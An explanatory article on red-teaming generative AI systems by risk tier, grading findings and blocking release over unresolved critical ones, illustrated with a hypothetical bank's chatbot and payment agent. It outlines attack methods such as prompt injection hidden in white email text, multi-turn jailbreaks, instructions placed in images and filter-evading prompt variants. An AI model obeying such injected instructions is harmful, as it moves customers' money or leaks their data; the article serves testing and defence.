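# Red-team testing by risk tier for generative AI, and the rule against releasing with unresolved critical findings

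## What a red-team finding is and what the release rule demands

Red teaming means attacking or misusing a system, with permission, to find how it fails before others do. For generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, testers mostly try to make a model, or a product built on one, do what its owner does not want, such as reveal private data or give dangerous instructions. A finding is a weakness that testers record, together with the evidence for it. Many organisations test their riskier systems harder and more often, grade every finding by severity, and forbid release while any finding of the highest severity is unresolved.

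*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams to probe classified systems for weaknesses. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition is still in use. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) found that in most exercises on generative AI, someone gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out bad behaviour,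 and analyses the results.

A hypothetical bank has three generative AI systems. System A summarises internal documents for staff. System B is a public chatbot that can look up a customer's account data. System C is an agent, a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. It reads customers' emails and can transfer up to $500 without human approval. The same model could run all three, but a bad decision by C can send a customer's money to a thief, while a bad summary from A wastes an employee's time.

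### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that every model receives in the same form, usually with automatic scoring, so anyone can compare models' scores. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers instead choose each prompt based on the last answer and keep probing wherever the system looks weak, so their results are hard to compare.

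Red-teaming can find a harm that nobody has yet listed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team got a language model to take part in a scam, then connected it to speech software to build a system that could talk a victim through a fraud from start to finish. The bank could use a benchmark to choose between two models for system C, but it would learn little from the score about how C uses its payment tool.

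Penetration testing is more closely related to red-teaming. It is also an attack with permission, but it targets the conventional parts of a system, such as servers, logins, networks and code. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software security community, distinguishes it from testing whether the model can withstand attack, and recommends both for agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues report two attacks that show why. In one, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, so an attacker could use a specially crafted file to make the server fetch internal resources, without having to fool a model. In the other, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This may work even if the code has no conventional bug, because language models often fail to tell instructions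 from data.

### Failure as a rate

A language model's harmful answer can be harder to reproduce than an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can normally trigger again by repeating the same steps. A model builds its answer piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt may produce a refusal now and compliance a minute later. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who has seen one prompt produce one harmful answer still does not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too. When their team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

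A finding about a model's behaviour needs an attack success rate, the share of attempts at a stated attack that succeed under a stated test. Suppose an attack works on average once in 50 attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has about a four in five chance of seeing no successes, and may well report that the system resisted the attack. A criminal who sends it a thousand times can expect about twenty successes. OWASP wants testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it is rare.

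Spring and Bawa don't accept that this sets AI apart. In *AI Red Teaming*, an article for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, they point to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are often hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing. They are probably right about how to organise the work, and a company that builds a separate testing department for AI may be wasting money. But hard-to-reproduce errors are the exception in ordinary software and the norm in language models. After a repair, one clean run is fair evidence that most software bugs are gone, but almost no evidence that a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) no longer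 works.

### The bare model and the finished system

Testers can send prompts straight to a model, or they can attack the finished product with its filters, databases, tools and permissions in place. The product may prove safer or less safe than the model alone. A filter might stop a jailbreak that works every time on the model, while a model that refuses every harmful request in testing may still move money once someone connects it to a payment tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that makes sense only at the level of the whole system. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions, used a prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

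OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send their attacks through the same filters. It also recommends a test without the model, in which the tester sends forged requests directly to the software that controls the tools. Testing only the model would not show the bank how System C's $500 limit is enforced. If the limit is only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, a well-written email may persuade the model to exceed it, but if the bank's payment server rejects any larger sum, the payment will fail however the email is worded.

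Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope much further and start red teaming before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the task needs AI at all. That is a good question, but it seldom yields a weakness that anyone could grade, fix and retest, which is the kind of finding that release rules apply to.

### One finding, from discovery to decision

Say that a tester at the bank sends system C an email with a line of white text on a white background, which orders a payment of $400 to an account that the tester controls. C makes the payment in 6 of 50 attempts, an attack success rate of 12%. (These figures are as invented as the bank.)

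The tester records the finding. The template in AI Council Toolkit's *Red-Teaming*, part of a set of model documents for AI governance, has fields for a description, severity, reproducibility, evidence, a recommended mitigation, an owner and a target date. Its options for reproducibility are "always", "sometimes" and "rare", which would put rates of 12% and 60% in the same category, so the bank does better to record the count. Someone then grades the finding, preferably using a table written before the test, as with Microsoft's bug bar for software flaws. The bank's table rates this finding critical because money leaves a customer's account without any human seeing the transfer.

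People outside the red team usually make the repair. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams devise the mitigations. Here, C's developers might have the payment server hold any transfer to a new payee until the customer confirms it. The testers then attack again under conditions they set beforehand, using both the original email and new variants. They also check that the repair has not created another vulnerability. Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming merely a performance without this loop of tracking, repair and verification, and other critics have called it security theatre.

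If C passes the retest, the bank closes the finding as resolved. If the attack still succeeds too often, the finding stays open and, because it is critical, blocks the release. Another possible outcome is that a named person signs a risk acceptance, a decision to proceed despite a known remaining risk. Few would object to that for a minor flaw, but the main dispute about the rule is whether anyone may do it for a critical one.

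### Three meanings of "critical"

A critical finding is a recorded weakness in the top severity grade, but people in the field also use "critical" to describe systems and models. The bank may well call C a critical system. In that case "critical" is a risk tier, which the bank assigns before testing according to the harm C could do, and which determines how thoroughly the testers examine it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging how dangerous its models' abilities are, has a "Critical" level that describes what a model can do, for instance in a cyberattack, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it.

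None of these implies another. System A could be in the lowest tier and still have a critical finding, if any clerk could get it to summarise the files of a fraud investigation. System C could have no finding worse than medium after testing and would still be in the top tier. The model inside C may fall far short of any capability threshold, but the system can still lose a customer $400. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a system need not be state of the art to do harm. The same model is a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

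### The rule and where it is written

The release rule forbids an organisation from releasing a system while it knows of an unresolved critical finding in that system. A finding is resolved once the organisation has fixed the weakness and the system has then passed a retest set in advance. A signature or a promised date for a fix does not resolve it.

The rule covers only critical findings that the bank knows about, so a bank that never tests system C has none and complies. A bank that gives one tester one afternoon is in nearly the same position, though its file looks better. There is no agreed measure of how much testing is enough, and Ofcom notes that without industry standards for red teaming, evaluators find it hard to know what good work looks like. As a partial remedy, OWASP suggests reporting every untested category of threat as a finding. This puts the omission on record, but it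 holds up a release only if someone grades the untested area as critical.

Who grades a finding matters just as much. If the manager who has promised a launch date can also downgrade a finding from critical to high, they can release the system without fixing the problem or breaking the rule. People can also disagree about what counts as a failed test. Under OWASP's procedure, a system may pass even if the attack worked, provided the attack set off an alert and the response would limit the damage enough to make the risk acceptable. This could be reasonable for system B, where staff might cut off a suspicious session, but with system C the money may be gone before anyone reads the alert.

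No official standard appears to contain the rule "no unresolved critical findings", in those words or others. The generative AI profile that NIST, the US standards institute, published in July 2024 suggests that organisations set their own minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment and have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Ofcom, in a paper that is expressly not formal guidance, counts it as good practice to keep open the option of ending a roll-out if the vulnerabilities are excessive. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's AI standard, from the Digital Transformation Agency, requires agencies to test for harmful inputs but only recommends red teaming.

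Industry frameworks mostly prescribe a process. The Cloud Security Alliance's remediation control requires a company to keep a risk-based plan for correcting audit findings, but allows the corrections to happen after launch. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark requires a security team to review model scan results and a business owner to sign off before production, but it sets no conditions under which the owner must refuse.

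The rule appears in companies' own policies, and in contracts where a buyer insists on it. Microsoft's Final Security Review did a similar job for ordinary software before generative AI. The nearest published version for AI is Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments*, which advises customers who use its automated testing tool. Developers submit the results of a red-teaming scan to a security team before an agent goes live. If the scan finds vulnerabilities above a set severity, the agent stays out of production until they have fixed them and run the scan again. Each organisation chooses its own severity threshold, so it could block a launch over any finding rated high or above, or set the threshold so high that it would hardly ever stop one.

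## Assigning the risk tier

A bank with a handful of testers can't attack every system equally hard, so it gives each one a risk tier before testing starts. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) use a definition in which each tier also has safeguards and responses specified in advance. If the bank chose system C's tier after seeing its test results, it could pick a tier that made them acceptable.

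Governments mostly tier AI by use, meaning whom a system affects and how badly. The companies that build the most powerful models tier them by capability, meaning what a model could help someone do. A bank that buys its model has to tier its systems by use, but it should also understand capability levels because its supplier will quote them.

### Tiering by use

The EU AI Act has two routes into its high-risk class. One covers products, and safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices. The other is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles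 people. The list includes credit scoring but not summarising documents, looking up balances or making small payments, so the high-risk class doesn't help the bank tell A, B and C apart.

In the United States, OMB, the White House budget office, set out a class called "high-impact AI" for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that it merged two Biden-era classes, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. A use belongs to the class if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of these:

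- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Kupor (2026) explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* how the US Office of Personnel Management, which he directs, interprets them. When an AI summarises job applications, the use generally falls outside the high-impact class if an official reads the whole file and could justify the decision from it. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact even though a person signs every decision. The distinction is sensible, but an agency chooses the class before it can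 watch its officials at work and be sure which case applies.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels for federal systems that make or support decisions about people's rights and interests. In the 2023 text, Level I impacts are little or none, usually brief and reversible. Level II impacts are moderate, short-term and likely reversible. Level III impacts are high, ongoing and sometimes difficult to reverse, and Level IV impacts are very high, irreversible and perpetual. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, but kept the four levels.

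Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions have a maximum combined score of 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above 75% at Level IV.

### Tiering by capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented ones.

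For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A Critical model could find and exploit such flaws across many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it called Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

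Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Another covers models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

The EU AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). This term is unrelated to "high-impact AI" in the US memorandum. The threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training the model. But that number doesn't directly measure what the model can do, so the Act lets developers contest the presumption and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*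 also covers systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes possible by lowering the barriers for attackers.

The supplier's capability level matters most for B, because anyone who jailbreaks a public chatbot may be able to use any of the underlying model's capabilities. The level is of little use for assessing A, which has no tools, or C, which could lose customers' money even with a weak model. If the supplier moves its model up a level, the bank should at least reassess B.

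### Five factors

To judge a system's risk, a deployer needs to know what harm a failure would do, whether strangers can reach the system, what data it can read, what actions it can take, and whether anyone can undo those actions. The deployer can find all of this out without measuring the model. The bank fills in this table from the three systems' designs.

| Factor | System A | System B | System C |
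|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | Staff waste time or rely on a wrong summary | A stranger sees a customer's finances | Customers lose money |
| Exposure to strangers | Staff only | Anyone can type to it | Anyone can try to get an email in front of it |
| Data reached | A library open to all staff | Customers' account data | Customers' emails |
| Actions | None | Looks up accounts | Transfers up to $500 without approval |
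| Reversibility | Staff can check the original | Nobody can recall leaked data | Hard once a thief has moved the money |

Strangers write some of the text that C reads, but a developer might well misjudge its exposure and describe it as internal because it has no public page and does not communicate with anyone outside the bank. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, includes unstructured data such as free text among the possible reasons for a higher impact level. This makes particular sense for language models, since attackers hide prompt injections in free text.

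Whether a loss is reversible depends on whose loss the bank is considering. If a customer's money is stolen, the bank could refund it the same day and bear the loss itself, but it cannot restore a customer's privacy.

### From impact and likelihood to a tier

The factors still have to be combined into a single tier. *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) provides tables for this, adapted from NIST's general guide to risk assessment.

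The impact scale has five levels. Very low means negligible harm. Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means serious harm, such as significant financial loss or significant but not life-threatening harm to individuals. High means severe or catastrophic harm, such as major financial loss or loss of life. Very high means several severe or catastrophic harms.

For likelihood, they offer both probabilities and frequencies. The frequencies are easier to use:

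- very low: less than once in ten years
- low: less than once a year, but more than once in ten years
- moderate: one to ten times a year
- high: ten to 100 times a year
- very high: more than 100 times a year.

The two ratings meet in a grid, in which Tier 1 is the highest risk and Tier 5 the lowest.

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
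|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Low | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Very low | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Hall and Atherton suggest using more kinds of testing as a system's risk rises from low to medium to high. The bank therefore groups the five tiers into three, with Tiers 4 and 5 as low, Tier 3 as medium, and Tiers 1 and 2 as high. To assign a system's tier, it lists the ways the system could go wrong, rates the impact and likelihood of each, and uses the highest-risk tier that results.

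**System A.** Wrong summaries will probably occur more than 100 times a year, but each does limited harm. Very high likelihood and low impact give Tier 4. System A could also reveal a confidential file that somebody has put in the open library by mistake. The bank expects this less than once a year, and the impact would be moderate, which also gives Tier 4. Since both risks are Tier 4, System A goes in the low tier.

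The worst plausible failure for **System B** is that a stranger prompts it to reveal another customer's account. The bank rates the impact as moderate because this would significantly harm an individual but not threaten anyone's life. It guesses that there would be 10 to 100 incidents a year if nothing stopped them, which gives Tier 3, so B goes in the medium tier. The guess can be rough because a moderate impact yields Tier 3 at any frequency above once a year.

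**System C.** The $500 limit applies to each transfer, so a thief who has found an email that works can send it again. One stolen payment of $500 is a minor loss, but one from each of 20,000 customers would total $10 million. The bank calls that a major financial loss, so the impact is high. The bank also assumes that thieves would return at least ten times a year if nothing stopped them, so the grid places C in Tier 2, the high tier. The bank doesn't yet know whether the $500 limit would hold under attack, but C belongs in this tier even if it does.

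C's result is shaky because it depends on a guess about how often such thefts would happen. If the bank had guessed five a year instead of ten, C would have been in Tier 3 with B, and there are no theft records for a payment agent that hasn't launched. M-25-21 avoids this kind of problem by presuming that certain listed uses are high-impact unless the agency documents why they are not. The bank could similarly put every system that can move money without approval in the high tier, unless someone shows in writing that it belongs lower. This rule is cruder than the grid, but it relies less on a guess.

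The grid also gives rare disasters a lenient rating. A catastrophe that the bank expects less than once in ten years falls in Tier 4, the same tier as summaries that annoy staff every day. That may be tolerable for a bank's chatbot, but it would be reckless for a model that might help someone build a weapon. This is a good reason for developers to set levels by a model's capabilities, without first estimating how often someone will misuse it.

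### One new permission

Some months after launch, customers complain that B can't update their phone numbers, so the developers give it that permission. The change is small, and B keeps the same model, users and prompt.

The bank also sends its security codes to those phone numbers. A stranger who persuades B to replace a customer's number can now receive the codes, log in as the customer and empty the account. The risk has therefore grown from leaked information to stolen accounts, with no $500 limit. A thief could repeat this on many customers, so the impact rises from moderate to high, while the likelihood stays high. On the grid, B moves from the medium tier to Tier 2, the high tier.

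The developers might not have considered this a change in risk, because B itself still can't transfer money. Whoever reviews a new permission has to ask what a thief could do with the result.

### How tiers go wrong

An organisation that assigns tiers by model puts A, B and C in the same tier because they run on the same model. A tiering record shows this mistake if it names the model and its supplier but doesn't list the product's tools and data. The mistake is tempting because suppliers publish a good deal about their models, while the bank has to work out for itself what C can access.

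Safeguards cause a subtler problem because they reduce risk if they work, but at this stage nobody has attacked them. Hall and Atherton suggest tiering questions that include whether standard privacy and security controls are in place. In Canada's questionnaire, safeguards can lower a system by a whole level. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If its department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the required 80%, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The department earns mitigation points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy assessments, which may be worthwhile but don't show that the system would withstand an attack.

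The bank can keep the tiers useful by taking into account what a system cannot reach, but not what it is supposed to refuse. If the bank ignored every safeguard, nearly every system could end up in the high tier. Anyone can confirm that A has no payment tool by looking at how it is built, but the red team has to test whether C refuses a thief's email. Warning signs in a tiering record include a score just below a boundary and a filter or approval step cited without naming a test of it.

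Missing knowledge can also lower a tier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This lets them continue the questionnaire, but a team that knows little about its system may get a lower level than one that has looked carefully. The bank would do better to give an unknown answer the highest score until someone finds the answer.

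A team can also divide a risky system into parts that each look harmless. One part of C reads emails but can't make payments, another makes payments but has no access to them, and a third passes requests between the two but holds no customer data. Each might be rated low-risk on its own, but together they let a stranger's email move a customer's money. If a product has several assessments and none follows an input through to its final effect, that suggests the system has been divided this way. Kupor deals with a similar problem in hiring. Using AI to draft interview questions doesn't decide anyone's application, but the questions later shape how officials judge applicants. He would treat the drafting as high-impact unless the agency checks the questions against the job's duties, and documents the check, before using them.

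Finally, a tier that was right at launch can go out of date, as B's did. Canadian departments have to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications to a system, but B's developers are unlikely to have called a phone number significant. The bank can avoid arguing over what counts as significant by reopening the tier whenever a system gains a tool, a data source or a new group of users. An auditor can check this by comparing the permissions in the tiering record with those in production. If they differ, or if the record predates the newest tool, nobody has re-tiered the system.

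### Who assigns the tier, and who may challenge it

The people who build a system know best what it can access, but they also have a reason to choose a lower tier, because a higher one means more testing before their launch date. Canada's directive still gives the assessment to the senior official responsible for the program. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a multidisciplinary team help complete it, and requires departments to consult their lawyers and publish the result, so outsiders can at least see it.

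Canada also requires outside review, but only for projects at Levels II, III and IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If a department wrongly places a system at Level I, no peer reviewer will see it and have a chance to notice the mistake. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would have reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system. This helps when a Level III system has been presented as Level II, but Level I systems would still go unreviewed. A bank could close this gap by having someone outside the product team check a random sample of its low-tier systems each year.

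When a US agency wants to take a use out of a presumed high-impact category, an appropriate official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. This puts the burden of explanation on whoever wants the lower classification. A bank could reasonably require consent instead, which is stronger than notification.

C's developers at the bank should write down its tools, its data, who can reach it and what it can do without approval. A risk officer who isn't responsible for the launch date should then assign the tier. Anyone who knows of a worse failure should be able to challenge the tier, including the red team, the fraud department and the staff who handle complaints. A challenger should have to describe a specific incident and say which rating it changes. If vague worries were enough, most systems would end up in the high tier and C would have to share its testers with all of them.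 The higher tier should apply while the risk officer considers a specific challenge, because a tier that is too high wastes some of the testers' time, whereas one that is too low may leave the dangerous part of a system untested.

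## Setting testing depth and frequency for each tier

A risk tier has no effect until the bank uses it to set how much testing a system gets. "Thorough red teaming" is too vague an instruction, because a tester could claim to have followed it after an afternoon at a chat window or three months inside the payment system. The bank has to break depth into parts that it can specify beforehand and check afterwards, and then decide how often to repeat the testing.

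### The parts of depth

The number of attempts is the easiest part to specify and the easiest to inflate, because 10,000 attempts could mean one prompt sent 10,000 times or 10,000 prompts sent once each. A plan should therefore state how many distinct attacks the testers will use, how many variants of each, and how many runs of each variant. For example, 40 attacks with 10 variants each and 25 runs per variant make 10,000 attempts. OWASP recommends making variants by swapping in synonyms, changing the encoding or altering the format, since a filter that catches one wording may miss another. OWASP also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately. A model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth, after an attacker has gradually reframed the request.

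A requirement for expert time should specify the number of days and the experts' qualifications. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design, debug and run the test. It suggests that experts have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. Doctorates are less useful to a bank. OWASP asks for people who know machine learning and people who know how to break into systems. The template from the AI Council Toolkit adds experts in the setting where the system works, which for system C would mean someone from the fraud department.

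Deciding how long those people should keep trying is harder. For evasion attacks, in which someone crafts an input that a model will misjudge, OWASP has testers search for such inputs for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. This is a better basis than a round number of days, and it works for other attacks too. A thief who could take $500 from each of thousands of customers would be willing to spend weeks attacking C, but hardly anyone would spend an evening trying to make A write a bad summary.

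Testers with more access can learn more in the time they have. An outsider sees only the system's replies, but a tester who also has the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs can often work out why an attack failed and spends less time guessing. Under the EU code, evaluators also get, where appropriate, the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that its developer never trained to refuse.

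Testing with the safeguards off shows how much a system depends on them. Suppose that C, with its filter running, resists all 100 of the testers' fraudulent emails. The bank can't tell from this result whether the model recognised the emails or the filter caught them. If 30 of the 100 succeed with the filter off, the bank learns that it depends on the filter and that one new way around it would expose customers. The bank still needs the ordinary test because 30% overstates the rate that customers face today, with the filter on.

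The bank can switch off its own filters, but its supplier is unlikely to provide a model without refusal training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as methods that require full access to a model's internals, and sometimes better, so the lack of such a model matters less.

Automated attacks take little staff time, and Microsoft came to rely on them when it had too many products to test by hand. Its free tool PyRIT generates variants of a prompt, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust automatic scoring for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but have relied on specialists for medicine and cybersecurity. They also had people talk to chatbots in the role of a user in distress, because only a person can assess how such a user might take the answer. The bank's system C is more dangerous than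 B but easier to score. Testers can check the payment log to see whether C sent money to a thief, but they have to read B's reply to decide whether a vague remark about a customer's "recent difficulties" gave away anything private.

Tests that use only typed English don't show how a model behaves in other languages or with images. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5, a family of Microsoft language models, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The developers had done the later training, including safety training, only in English, yet refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. It is still unknown whether they would carry over to languages with far less training text. In another operation, a model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when testers wrote their instructions on a picture. The bank should therefore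 test B in every language its customers use, and test C with instructions inside attached images if C can open them. It can skip attacks that depend on abilities a model lacks. For example, a small model that can't decode base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, can't obey an instruction hidden in it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such a test a waste of resources.

Outside testers have no launch date to protect, and developers who sign the EU code must use them in addition to their own teams. The exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Outside testers may also have interests of their own. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial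 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), relies on third-party testing, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* criticises an arrangement in which the same entity certifies agents and insures them. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it isn't neutral either. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to look hard for them, though it may also want more customers to pass.

The last part of testing depth is how much of the system the testers attack besides the model. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), suggests including the prompts, memory, tools, credentials, transaction limits and points of human approval.

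Even system A includes more than a model, because it searches an index of the document library. OWASP recommends putting a test document through the real indexing process and checking that a document disappears from the index and any cache once someone deletes or restricts it. If a clerk saves a confidential file in the open library and a colleague removes it an hour later, A may still be able to summarise it.

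The testers also need to know whether to attack the live system or a copy. The AI Council Toolkit's template lists production systems as an example of what to leave out of scope, but EU law requires banks' most demanding security tests to take place on them. Testing on a copy protects real customers, but the copy may differ from the live system in a setting nobody checked. The bank could do most of C's testing on a copy, then repeat a sample of the attacks in production using accounts it owns.

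### Published schedules and who has to follow them

Hall and Atherton assign low-risk systems only model testing, which can be largely automated. Medium-risk systems also get red teaming, and high-risk systems get both, plus structured experiments and human feedback. The aim is to save people's time for the systems that need it.

The AI Council Toolkit numbers its tiers in the opposite direction, with tier 4 the riskiest. It doesn't require red teaming at tier 1. It recommends red teaming at tier 2 for generative AI that customers use, and requires it at tier 3. At tier 4, red teaming must come before any request for an exception, which suggests that such systems are normally rejected.

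The two templates would treat the bank's systems similarly, with no red teaming for A and at least some for B and C. This is too lenient on A, because a benchmark of its model wouldn't test the document library, where a serious leak could start. A tester could examine the library in two days. The templates are also too vague about C. Neither sets a number of hours or attempts, so a bank could give C's testers a single afternoon and still follow both. *Security for AI*, a playbook from HackerOne, which sells security testing, has four readiness levels, from baseline checks to continuous validation. It uses a risk score to match each system to a level and a testing strategy. The options include penetration tests, AI red teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

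All of these are templates that an organisation can adopt, change or ignore. NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, is also voluntary. Hall and Atherton aligned their template with the draft of that profile.

The EU's code of practice has more legal weight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but helps developers comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that don't sign the code must meet the Act's duties another way. Signatories run light, often automated evaluations at points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when a new group of users gets access. They carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

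The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The bank isn't one of them, though its supplier may be. The code applies to models, not finished systems, although developers are supposed to consider foreseeable uses. Even a supplier that spent the full 20 days on its model is unlikely to have tested this bank's payment tool.

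### What Microsoft's team could cover

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. That is a little over 20 operations a year. Their paper has 26 authors, which is a rough guide to the effort involved but not a staff count. Partner teams helped by running the safety benchmarks.

Testing 100 products every quarter would take 400 product tests a year. Microsoft's team tested fewer than 30 products a year, so it would have had to work about fifteen times as fast or make each test far shallower. This comparison is rough because the number of operations doesn't show how deep each one went. Still, few organisations have Microsoft's resources, and one that promises a deep quarterly test of every system probably can't do it.

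### Calendar rules and change triggers

If developers give C a new tool in January, the bank shouldn't wait until a scheduled test in March, so it needs rules that trigger a test after a change. It also needs scheduled tests, because attackers can invent a new jailbreak when nothing at the bank has changed. Most published rules use both.

AIUC-1 requires third-party tests at least every three months, according to *What is AIUC-1* by the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint. The standard is voluntary unless a customer or insurer insists on it.

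The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms and covers their computer systems in general. According to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, firms must test critical systems at least once a year and again after larger changes, incidents or upgrades. Firms that regulators class as critical must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers the firm is likely to face.

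Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces the rule for these larger tests, which must take place at least every three years on live production systems. Each test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, and the authority may ask a firm to test more or less often. The European Commission's technical standards for the tests follow TIBER-EU, an existing European framework. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide, gives a minimum of 12 weeks of active attack, far more than most AI red teams get. But the test might not cover C unless C supports a function in scope, and C's model could change several times before the next test.

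A draft requirement from HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, calls for security assessments such as red teaming before an organisation deploys a new model or new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't require a test when an existing system gains a new capability. If C's developers let it change payees' details as well as pay them, they have added neither a model nor infrastructure, so the bank could wait a year to test the change.

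The EU code has broader triggers for reassessment. A developer has to reassess its model if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to more tools, a new kind of use, a serious incident, and a better evaluation method that casts doubt on the old results. If the developer makes a change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the regulator an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

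AIUC's proposed list of triggers suits a bank best. It includes changes to the model's version or safety settings, the system prompt, data sources, tools, permissions, transaction limits, the agent's memory and autonomy, and the customers it serves. It also includes events outside the system, such as a near miss or a new threat. Under this list, system B's new permission to update phone numbers would have triggered a reassessment.

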